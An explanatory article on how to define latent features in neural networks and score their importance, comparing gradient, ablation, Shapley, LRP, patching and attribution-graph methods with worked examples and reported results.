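# Scoring the importance of a neural network's latent features, and using the scores to test robustness

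## Latent features, decisions and what an importance score measures

An artificial neural network computes an output, such as a label for a photograph, through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and training fits the numbers in those steps to examples. Researchers call the intermediate quantities that the network computes latent features. Nobody chooses what these features are. Some correspond to things a person would name, such as a pair of glasses, but many do not, and even a highly accurate network may depend on features its makers would object to. An importance score gives each feature a number meant to express its role in the network's decision, and people have used such scores to choose what to visualise, which tests to write and how to train. What a score measures depends on how one defines "feature" and "importance", and both terms have more than one definition.

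### A classifier small enough to work by hand

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. We can treat the inputs as the brightness of two pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so that the network sorts two-pixel images into label 1 and label 2. A layer is a row of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values in the preceding layer by trained parameters, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum to get the neuron's activation. ReLU, the common choice of activation function, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

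For the image (0, 1), the sums in the first hidden layer are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. The second hidden layer then has sums 3, −2 and 8 and activations 3, 0 and 8. Call these last three values *p*, *q* and *r*. Huang and colleagues leave the final parameters open, so suppose that

$$\text{logit}_1 = p + 2q + 0.5r = 7, \qquad \text{logit}_2 = 2p - q = 6.$$

A logit is the raw score for a class, and the decision is the label with the largest logit. In this example, the decision is label 1, with a logit of 7 against 6. Working classifiers follow the same scheme with far more numbers. *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2022) examines a small network for recognising handwritten digits that still has about 312,000 trained parameters.

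### Five kinds of feature

The simplest option is to treat each neuron as a feature. In the convolutional layers common in image networks, each channel can be a feature instead, where a channel is a grid of neurons applying the same small filter at every position. This option needs no fitting, and every feature is something the network actually computes. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the input, which makes them hard to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the explanations. One is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Another explanation applies even when the layer has enough dimensions. If a layer stores two properties on separate neurons, rotating that arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both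 properties without changing the information the layer holds.

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly do not establish what it represents. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment in which annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for coordinates of the language model BERT. They also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the same space, and in 14% of random sets of sentences.

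A feature can also be a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer, with fixed weights, which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most over a dataset, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of each other. Neither method needs labels, and either can reduce a large layer to a few numbers (Alshareef and colleagues kept three per layer).

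The drawback, at least for principal components, is that a direction's variance is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a language model in which the highest-variance direction at one site had no functional effect beyond the first position in the text. They also describe an experiment that split a model's internal vector for a concept into a small part, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part for that of a second concept put the second concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Three components chosen for their variance could easily leave out what the output depends on.

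Labelled examples let an analyst look for a chosen concept directly. To find a direction for glasses, for example, the analyst collects activations for images with and without glasses, then either takes the difference between the two averages or trains a simple linear classifier (a linear probe) to tell them apart. Shi and colleagues report that, across 500 concepts, five supervised methods trained on small synthetic datasets detected concepts better than sparse-autoencoder units. However, these methods need labelled data and can find only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand, so they miss a model's dependence on anything nobody suspected.

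Sparse autoencoders address that last problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations *a* as a sum of many features with few active at once:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of *f* is a unit, a candidate feature that nobody had to name in advance, and one layer may have tens of thousands of them. Training penalises the difference between $\hat a$ and *a*, and also penalises activity in *f*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the first penalty is directly tied to the original model's behaviour. The second favours short descriptions and has side effects.

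One of these is feature splitting, where a concept is divided among several narrower units. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an autoencoder with separate units for words beginning with a capital L and a small l. This does little harm if the analyst notices it. Splitting is worse when no unit represents the general concept, because the model's behaviour may depend on that concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate units for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. A split need not reflect anything in the data. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two clusters, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 units scored better on the training objective than the best two-unit dictionary over a wide range of penalty strengths.

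The other side effect, feature absorption, is harder to spot. A unit for a general concept stays at zero on some of the concept's special cases because a more specific unit carries the general concept's information there. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this in terms of sets, with the parent concept's unit off on a part of the child concept that has positive probability. Chanin and colleagues found a unit that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", where a unit for that word was active instead and also carried the first-letter information. When they set the "short" unit to zero, the difference between the correct letter's logit and the average logit of the wrong letters fell by more than 6. No other unit had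 an effect above 0.5.

The arithmetic of the penalty explains why this happens. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability that a word starts with S but is not "short", and $p_{11}$ the probability that it is "short". Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). In the simplified model that Shi and colleagues set out, the reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the expected activity penalty is

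$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

Each increase in absorption therefore lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Average rates reached about 0.35 on the first-letter task. More recent training methods are designed to reduce absorption. For instance, *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one feature over redundant units.

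Both effects distort importance scores. After the split into capital and small L, only one of the two units is active on a given word, so the score for that word is unchanged, but each unit's average score over a dataset falls. Under absorption, the "starts with S" unit scores zero on "short". That score is correct for the unit but understates the importance of the concept, because the network does use the word's first letter.

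The fifth kind comes from outside the network. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses StyleGAN, a network that generates images, and changes one of its 9,088 internal channels at a time. A channel might alter the eyebrows of a generated face, or the lighting. The great advantage is that anyone can see what has changed. However, the method needs a good generator for the subject, and the generator's channels are imperfectly separated, so changing the glasses may shift the eyebrows a little. The space the paper uses scores 0.75 for disentanglement, against 0.54 for an alternative space in the same generator.

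A generator's channel is a latent feature of the generator, not of the classifier being tested, and it affects the classifier only through the finished image. If changing the channel changes the classifier's logit, this shows that the classifier responds to the resulting change in the image, but not which of the classifier's own latent features produce the response.

### Four questions in one word

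One classifier in Chen and colleagues' paper detects glasses in photographs of faces. Changing the eyebrows or the skin colour, but not the glasses, lowered its confidence on one face and produced a wrong decision on another. Whether skin colour is important to this classifier depends on which of four questions one is asking.

The first concerns sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the feature changed a little. For a smooth function, this is the derivative of the output with respect to the feature. In the two-pixel network, the sensitivity of the first logit is 1 for *p*, 2 for *q* and 0.5 for *r*. The logit is most sensitive to *q*, even though *q* is zero and adds nothing to the present score. The glasses detector is evidently sensitive to skin colour, at least on some faces.

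A feature's contribution is how much of the current output it accounts for, compared with a baseline, the value the feature takes when it counts as absent. To measure it, one replaces the feature's value with the baseline, runs the rest of the network again (an ablation) and records the change in the output. With a baseline of zero, *p* contributes 3 to the first logit, *q* nothing and *r* 4. If the baselines are instead averages over a whole dataset, say 1 for *p* and 6 for *r*, then *p* contributes 2 and *r* contributes 1, so *p* now ranks above *r*. Likewise, on a face of average skin colour, skin colour contributes nothing relative to the average, however sensitive the detector is to it.

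The choice of output matters just as much. Setting *p* to zero lowers the first logit from 7 to 4, so *p* seems to support label 1. But it also lowers the second logit from 6 to 0, which widens label 1's margin from 1 to 4, so *p* counts against label 1 when importance is measured on the margin. Chen and colleagues score single logits, while Chanin and colleagues score a difference between logits, so their scores are not directly comparable.

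Readability is a weaker property than either. Skin colour may well be readable from the hidden layers of a face classifier whether or not the glasses logit depends on it. In a study of chess-playing models cited by Shi and colleagues, probes on an untrained, randomly initialised network scored 0.89 out of 1 at reading castling rights, which correlate with the move number in the input. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. A good probe supports the lowest two, which are that the information is present and that a given kind of decoder can recover it. The claim that changing the feature changes behaviour comes only at the fifth level, and the sixth requires a mechanistic account that makes correct new predictions.

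Whether the feature *should* matter depends on the task and can't be determined by measuring the network. Chen and colleagues call a feature task-relevant if some pair of inputs that differ only in that feature have different correct labels, and task-irrelevant otherwise. A task-irrelevant feature is spurious if, for some such pair, the logit of the target class moves by more than a set threshold. Skin colour is irrelevant to wearing glasses, so its effect on the detector makes it spurious. The presence of frames also moves the logit, as it should. A high importance score is therefore neither good nor bad until the feature's relevance has been judged, either by a person or, as in Chen and colleagues' system, by a second model that compares the pictures.

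### One input or a whole dataset

Huang and colleagues separate explanations of a single input from explanations of the whole model, and importance scores divide the same way. A gradient or an ablation scores a feature for one image. Alshareef and colleagues compute a single score per feature from a large sample of training data. Scores for one class fall between these two, and they make sense because a channel can matter a great deal for one label and hardly at all for the rest.

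Combining single-input scores into a dataset score requires an averaging rule, and the choice of rule can change the result. A feature that adds 4 to a logit on half the images and subtracts 4 on the other half has an average effect of zero but an average absolute effect of 4. A feature that decides only a few rare cases, like the unit for the word "short", scores near zero under any average, though a tester may be looking for those cases. Such features seem common, so a ranking made on one photograph may not hold for the next. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 236 generator channels strongly affected one glasses classifier, but only 94 did so on more than one input. For a second classifier, the figures were 60 out of 450.

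### Robustness, adversarial examples and distribution shift

Much of the interest in importance scores comes from the search for network failures. A network is robust if it keeps the right output when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Huang and colleagues define a network as locally robust around an input if it gives the same label to every input within a stated region around it.

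Suppose a network classifies an input *x* as a person would. An adversarial example is another input $\hat x$, within a small distance *d* of *x*, that a person would label the same way as *x* but the network labels differently. In the two-pixel network, raising the first pixel from 0 to 0.1 produces one. The values of *p*, *q* and *r* become 3.7, 0 and 6.7, the logits become 7.05 and 7.4, and the decision flips to label 2, although few people would call it a different image. Huang and colleagues give a full-scale example, in which a network reads a traffic light as red instead of green after a change to one pixel.

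Distribution shift concerns a population of inputs instead of a single one. The inputs a network receives in use differ, in kind or in proportion, from those it trained on, as when a detector trained on studio portraits has to work on images from dashboard cameras. No individual photograph has to be unusual or tampered with. Spurious features can cause errors under such a shift, since a cue that accompanied glasses in the training set may not do so elsewhere. The two ideas overlap in practice, as Alshareef and colleagues attack 10,000 images at once and treat the result as a shifted dataset.

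### From input variables to hidden features

The older scores apply to inputs. For a table of data, they rank variables such as age, sex and education. For images, they rank pixels. A saliency map colours each pixel by the gradient of the class score, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. Layer-wise relevance propagation, published in 2015, works back from the output and assigns each pixel a share of it. These maps show where the evidence is in the image, but often not what it is. When Chen and colleagues clustered such maps for the glasses task, the maps kept highlighting the area around the eyes, which did not show whether the classifier was responding to the glasses or to something next to them.

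From 2017, software testers measured how many of a network's neurons a test set activates, much as they count the lines of a program that a test runs. Such counts treat every neuron alike. Work at Liverpool in 2021 replaced neurons with a few extracted features per layer, but still gave them equal weight. The 2022 paper by Alshareef and colleagues gave each feature its own score, using a small probabilistic model of how the features occur together, and proposed the scores as a basis for testing. *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) then built the tests. The 2022 paper describes an importance value as indicating a feature's role in the decision process, but also states that its scheme does not yet relate the latent features to the network's decisions.

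## Scoring features by running the network

The scores in this section are computed from the activations, trained parameters, or gradients of the network under study, or from its output after an analyst has altered a feature. They measure different things and require very different amounts of computation, which we can count in passes. A forward pass computes the output from the input. A backward pass then computes the derivative of one output with respect to every activation, and takes about as long as one or two forward passes. To score *n* features, the fastest methods need one pass of each kind, ordinary ablation needs one forward pass per feature, and exact Shapley values need $2^n$ forward passes.

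### Gradients and activations

Let *F* be the output to explain, such as a logit, and $h_i$ the value of feature *i*. The gradient score, $\partial F/\partial h_i$, measures how sensitive *F* is to small changes in $h_i$. One forward pass and one backward pass compute it for every neuron. If the feature is a direction in a layer, its score is the dot product of that direction with the gradient of *F* with respect to the layer's activations.

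The simplest contribution score multiplies a feature's activation by its outgoing weight, the trained parameter connecting it to the output. In the two-pixel network, this reproduces the zero-baseline contributions to the first logit (3 for *p*, 0 for *q*, 4 for *r*) without a rerun or a backward pass. These values are exact because the logit is the sum of the three products. For a feature in an earlier layer, the score covers only its direct connection to the output, if it has one. Gradient × activation, $h_i\,\partial F/\partial h_i$, also includes the feature's effects through later layers, but requires one backward pass.

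Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same features in opposite orders. For example, if *y* = 4*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2, then *y* = 2.4. The gradient is 4 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so *a* ranks first by sensitivity. Setting *a* to zero lowers *y* by 0.4 and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 2, so *b* ranks first by contribution. If 0.1 and 2 are also the features' average values, replacing either feature with its average changes nothing, and both score 0. All three results are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, setting it to zero measures how much it contributes to the current output, and replacing it with its average measures how much the output depends on its difference from a typical value.

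The same gap appears in trained networks. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranks sparse-autoencoder units for image patches by their effect on a feature of the whole image, using either sensitivity alone or sensitivity weighted by activation. The unit ranked second by the weighted score ranked 146th by sensitivity. Its sensitivity was only 0.004, but its average activation was 239.

### Adding up gradients along a path

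A gradient measures how the output responds to small changes around a single point, so it can be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a hidden unit computes *h* = 2*x* and the output is the smaller of *h* and 1. At *x* = 1 the output is at its maximum, so both the gradient and gradient × activation are 0, although lowering *x* to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Gradient × activation can also overstate a feature's effect. If the output is max(*h* − 1, 0) and *h* = 1.1, the score is 1.1 although the output is only 0.1.

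Integrated gradients avoid both errors. The method moves from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input *x* in small steps and adds up the gradients on the way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it from pixels to hidden units and named the result conductance:

$$\text{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad \text{at the input } x' + \alpha(x - x').$$

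In the ceiling example, the gradient is 1 while *h* rises from 0 to 1 and 0 while it rises from 1 to 2, so the conductance is 1. In the overshooting example, the conductance is 0.1. The conductances within any one layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

The original formula went through every input variable separately, which was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one test to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that the version above is equivalent. This version needs only each feature's value and gradient at *m* points along the path. A feature's score is the sum, over all steps, of its gradient times the change in its value. Computing the scores takes *m* forward and *m* backward passes, however many features the layer has. How large *m* should be depends on how sharply the gradients change along the path. *Massive Activations Confound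 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which integrates over sparse-autoencoder units directly, starts with 16 intervals and doubles the number up to 128.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested an Inception image classifier on 100 images, comparing the scores of top-ranked filters with the drop in the logit when they removed each filter. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance, and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that this test favours gradient × activation, because removing one filter at a time is close to a small local step. Conductance did better in a second test, where they trained new classifiers on only the five highest-scoring filters. Accuracy averaged 69% with conductance and 57% with gradient × activation. These are old networks, but the near-zero correlation for activation alone is a good reason not to rank features by how strongly they activate.

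### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the whole output, but it needs only one forward pass and one backward sweep, and no baseline input. The sweep starts with the output as the total relevance. Each neuron *k* then hands its relevance to the neurons *j* in the layer before it, in proportion to what they fed into its sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} h_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k,$$

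where $w_{jk}$ is the trained parameter from *j* to *k*. In the two-pixel network, the first logit's relevance of 7 splits into the same 3, 0 and 4. If a neuron in the first hidden layer supplied 2 of the 3 units in *p*'s sum, it would receive 2 of *p*'s 3 units of relevance, plus its share of *r*'s. To score a hidden layer, one stops the sweep there. The total remains 7 at every layer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends the method for auditing which variables a model relies on, and not for finding where the system it models is unstable.

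When the positive and negative inputs to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator in LRP's rule approaches zero and the shares become enormous. Practitioners therefore adjust the rule for each type of layer. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, and the γ-rule enlarges the positive parameters so that positive contributions count for more. Transformers, the networks behind language models, need further rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds the attention weights (which control how much each word draws on the others) and the normalisation factors constant, and halves the relevance where the network multiplies two signals. On a linear layer, the unadjusted rule gives the same result as gradient × activation, so most of the difference between the two methods comes from these adjustments, and analysts who choose different ones can get different scores from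 the same network.

The adjustments seem to help. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masks genes in order of their scores and measures how well each ranking captures the model's behaviour. The better of two LRP variants scored 1.28 against 1.16 for integrated gradients on one model, and 5.14 against −1.58 on another. However, this tested only input scores, and a method that ranks inputs well may not rank hidden features well.

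### Removing a feature

Ablation measures an effect instead of estimating it. With $b_i$ as the baseline value of feature *i*, the score is

$$\Delta_i = F(h) - F(h \text{ with } h_i = b_i).$$

This takes *n* + 1 forward passes for *n* features on one input. The choice of $b_i$ determines what the difference means.

Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse-autoencoder unit, which is at zero on most inputs. It is a worse baseline for a neuron whose activation stays near 6, because zeroing that neuron puts the network in a state that no input produces. Replacing the activation with its mean avoids such an extreme value and measures how much the feature's departure from its average matters. But the mean can also be a value that never occurs, as when a feature is always either 0 or 10.

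A resampled baseline takes the feature's value from a second input, a method called activation patching, and requires one extra pass. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) favour it in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, because the replacement is always a value the network would produce. The score depends on how the two inputs differ. In the function *y* = 4*a* + *b*, if the first input has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2 and the second has *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 1, patching *a* raises *y* by 0.8 and patching *b* lowers it by 1. In a language model, a second sentence that differs only in one name isolates how the model handles names, whereas a random sentence also brings in the effects of every other difference.

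Ablation often takes less compute for sparse autoencoders than their size suggests. A public autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 32,768 units but keeps only 16 active at each position in the text. Zeroing an inactive unit changes nothing, so scoring all 32,768 units at that position takes 17 passes. This shortcut does not work with mean or resampled baselines, which may give an inactive unit a positive value.

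### Sharing credit between redundant features

Removing features one at a time gives misleading scores when one feature can substitute for another. For example, if *y* = max(*a*, *b*) and *a* = *b* = 1, setting either feature to zero leaves the output at 1, so both ablation scores are 0. Yet setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by averaging over the orders in which features could be restored. Start with both features at zero. If *a* comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and *b* then adds nothing. If *b* comes first, it gets the 1 and *a* gets nothing. The average is 0.5 each. In general, with *N* the set of *n* features and *v*(*S*) the output when only the features in *S* keep their values,

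$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The scores add up to the full output minus the output with every feature at baseline.

Near such a tie, the methods give very different scores. If *b* is 0.99 instead of 1, the gradient and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero both give scores of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Zero ablation gives 0.01 and 0, and the Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495. Only the Shapley values reflect that *b* alone would have produced almost the same output.

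Exact Shapley values require the network's output for every subset of features, which for 20 features is just over a million runs. The usual substitute is to sample random orders of the features, which takes about *n* forward passes per order for *n* features. Ghorbani and Zou applied sampled Shapley values to neurons in 2020. Other approximations use the network's structure. For a linear function, no sampling is necessary, and Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient × activation are equal if they use the same baseline.

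### Directions that stand for a concept

The methods so far score features that the analyst already has. TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced, starts from a concept chosen by a person. The analyst trains a linear probe at one layer to tell images with stripes, say, from random images. The direction *v* at right angles to the probe's boundary represents stripes. For an image *x* of a zebra, the score is the directional derivative

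$$S(x) = \nabla_h F(h(x)) \cdot v,$$

and the TCAV score for the class is the share of zebra images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. Repeating the procedure with other random images shows whether the result exceeds chance. Fitting the direction takes one forward pass per example, and scoring takes one forward and one backward pass per zebra image.

In the two-pixel network, a direction that raises *p* by 1 and lowers *r* by 1 has a directional derivative of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the first logit. The class score uses only the sign of this derivative, so a concept that raises the zebra logit by a negligible amount on every image gets a perfect 1. TCAV therefore does not estimate how much a concept contributes. Like other methods that use supervised directions, it also covers only the concepts somebody tries, and Dhamdhere and colleagues add that a network may represent things differently from people.

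### From ablation to attribution patching

Language models make the cost of ablation hard to ignore, since autoencoders at every layer can supply far more candidate features than anyone would test one by one. Attribution patching replaces the reruns with a first-order estimate. One runs the original input and a second input, takes a single backward pass on the original, and computes

$$F(\text{patched}) - F(\text{original}) \approx \left(h_i^{\text{second}} - h_i^{\text{original}}\right)\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}.$$

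Scoring every feature at once takes two forward passes and one backward pass. With zero in place of the second input's value, the estimated drop in the output is gradient × activation, so this product is a first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this to sparse-autoencoder units in Pythia-70M. The two inputs in each pair differ in grammatical number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output to explain is the difference in log probability between "are" and "is". An autoencoder never reproduces the model's activations perfectly, so they write each activation as $a = \hat a + \varepsilon$, where $\hat a$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Keeping the error in the sum leaves the model's computation unchanged and lets them score its importance too. The error accounted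 for 1 to 15% of the variance.

Plain attribution patching was accurate for most units but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, which takes more compute because they had to treat successive layers separately. They kept the features above a threshold, replaced everything else with its average and checked how much of the behaviour remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of it, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat favours the features, since each error node is an entire vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output), performance dropped severely. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out that these nodes are black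 boxes in a circuit that should be interpretable.

### How well the estimates match

The accuracy of attribution patching depends on its straight-line approximation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They patched 100 pairs of prompts in eight language models and compared the estimates with the results of true activation patching. The correlation was 0.006 for the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, so the estimates were useless there. Replacing the gradient with LRP's propagation coefficient, a method they call relevance patching, raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same number of passes. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

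The plain estimate can do well on other networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching in two robot-control models and finds a correlation of 0.946 between them in GR00T N1.7. In the other model, π0.5, the estimated effect of changing direction words was the largest positive effect of any type, but the true effect was negative. An approximation that works on one network may fail on another, but a few dozen real ablations are enough to check.

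In a broader comparison, Mueller and colleagues used each method to score the connections between a model's components. They then kept only the highest-scoring fraction and measured how closely the reduced model matched the full one, repeating this for many fractions. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. The results below are for the Mary-and-John task and multiple-choice questions, and all use resampled baselines.

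| Scoring method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients between the two activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it needs so much compute. They also point out that the effect of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, which is the max(*a*, *b*) problem again. Integrated gradients between inputs did best on average, and it took five steps without needing to treat layers separately. The baseline mattered as much as the method. On GPT-2, attribution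 patching scored 0.03 with resampled values and 0.29 with averages, although the evaluation also used resampled values, which favoured the resampled baseline.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored 116 autoencoder units in GPT-2 Small on movie-review sentences. Approximate Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient × activation had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. They then changed each unit and measured the effect on the difference between the model's logits for "wonderful" and "awful". The three methods' scores had correlations of only 0.28, 0.28 and 0.20 with the size of that effect. The design probably explains part of the gap, since the scores measured the units' importance to a small separate classifier that took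 them as input, while the interventions acted on the language model.

### Attribution graphs

The scores above attach a number to each feature but leave open how it acts on the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, score the links between features as well. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the output of the neuron layers there and further on. For a given prompt, they add the prediction errors back as fixed quantities and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and the link from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

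$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from *s* to *t*. This is activation times outgoing weight once more, and the incoming links of a feature add up exactly to its value before the activation function.

To get an importance score from the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the links, rescale them so that the links into each node sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix *A*. Influence along paths of every length is

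$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A feature's score is its entry in the row of *B* for the output, or the average of its entries for several candidate outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an output receives 0.6 of its input from feature *t*, 0.3 from feature *s* and 0.1 from an error node, and that *t* receives half its input from *s* and half from the words of the prompt. Then *t* scores 0.6, and *s* also scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, although its direct link to the output is half as strong as *t*'s. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the output can score as high as one that promotes it.

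Error nodes have no incoming links, so any influence that reaches the output through them goes unexplained. In the small example, if *s* takes all its input from the prompt, 0.9 of the influence traces back to the words and 0.1 stops at the error. Ameisen and colleagues call the traceable share the replacement score. It was 0.61 for one of their example graphs, and 0.37 when they used separate transcoders for each layer. The graph also shows what information moves between words but not why, because attention is frozen.

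Training the transcoder takes the most compute, an estimated 210 hours or so on an H100 processor for a model with two billion parameters. After that, each graph requires one backward pass per active feature, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers a free library for building the graphs. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to an image generator, tests 870 ordered pairs of features per graph against real ablations, and reports comparable fidelity.

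Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of units active introduce another source of error. Removing one unit shifts the scores at the next layer, so some units there drop out of the selection and others enter it. An attribution graph keeps the original selection and misses these changes. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that zeroing a single unit changed the selection in 74 to 89% of cases across five public pairs of autoencoders. On one pair, repeating the selection after applying the predicted shift to the scores cut the median error in the next layer's unit values from 0.739 to 0.121, but the corrected values predicted the change in the model's output less accurately.

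### Sets of neurons across layers

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, published in May, extend LRP to any set of neurons, including sets that span several layers. Their basic unit is a walk, a chain with one neuron from each layer between input and output. Its relevance is a product of LRP shares:

$$R(n^{(0)}, \dots, n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)})\prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n^{(l-1)} \mid n^{(l)}).$$

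Here $n^{(l)}$ is the chosen neuron in layer *l*, and $R(n^{(l-1)} \mid n^{(l)})$ is the fraction of $n^{(l)}$'s relevance that goes to $n^{(l-1)}$. The relevances of all walks sum to 1, though individual ones can be negative. The relevance of a set of neurons is the sum over all walks that pass through the set in every layer it covers. In the two-pixel network, *p* has 3/7 of the first logit's relevance. If a neuron in the first hidden layer supplies two thirds of *p*, that neuron and *p* have a joint relevance of 2/3 × 3/7 = 2/7.

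A backward sweep that drops every unselected neuron in the chosen layers gives the total without listing the walks, of which even a small digit classifier has millions. Because the scores always sum to 1, they can also be compared across layers. In a test with 100 time steps where only step 80 determined the label, the normalised scores peaked at step 80, while an unnormalised version became very large at the earliest steps.

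To check the scores, Xiong and colleagues measured how much two groups of neurons, *A* and *B*, contribute jointly:

$$C = F - F_{\setminus A} - F_{\setminus B} + F_{\setminus A,B},$$

where the subscript lists what they removed. (For the two features of max(*a*, *b*), this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, a sign of redundancy.) On a digit classifier, joint relevance across two layers had a correlation of 0.95 with *C*, compared with 0.46 for the sum of ordinary LRP scores and 0.20 for the effect of removing both groups. On channels of VGG16, an image classifier, the figures were 0.53, 0.0005 and 0.04. The advantage shrank to 0.40 against 0.33 and 0.34 when they grouped neurons into clusters. None of the alternatives was designed to isolate an interaction, so their low scores are less damning than they look. They do show that adding up single-neuron scores is a poor way to find neurons that work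 together.

### Choosing a method

The table gives the computation needed for one input with *n* features, where *m* is the number of steps along a path and *k* is the number of random orders.

| Question | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What would a small change in each feature do? | Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Does a class respond to a concept I can illustrate? | TCAV | 1 forward, 1 backward, plus 1 forward per concept example |
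| What makes up the present output? | Gradient × activation or LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| What explains the difference between two inputs? | Attribution or relevance patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| The same, where the network saturates | Conductance or integrated gradients | *m* forward, *m* backward |
| What happens if this feature goes? | Ablation | *n* + 1 forward |
| How should redundant features share the credit? | Sampled Shapley values | about *kn* forward |
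| Through which other features does it act? | Attribution graph | 1 backward per active feature, after training a transcoder |
| Which neurons in different layers work together? | Normalized relevance measure | 1 forward, 1 backward sweep per set |

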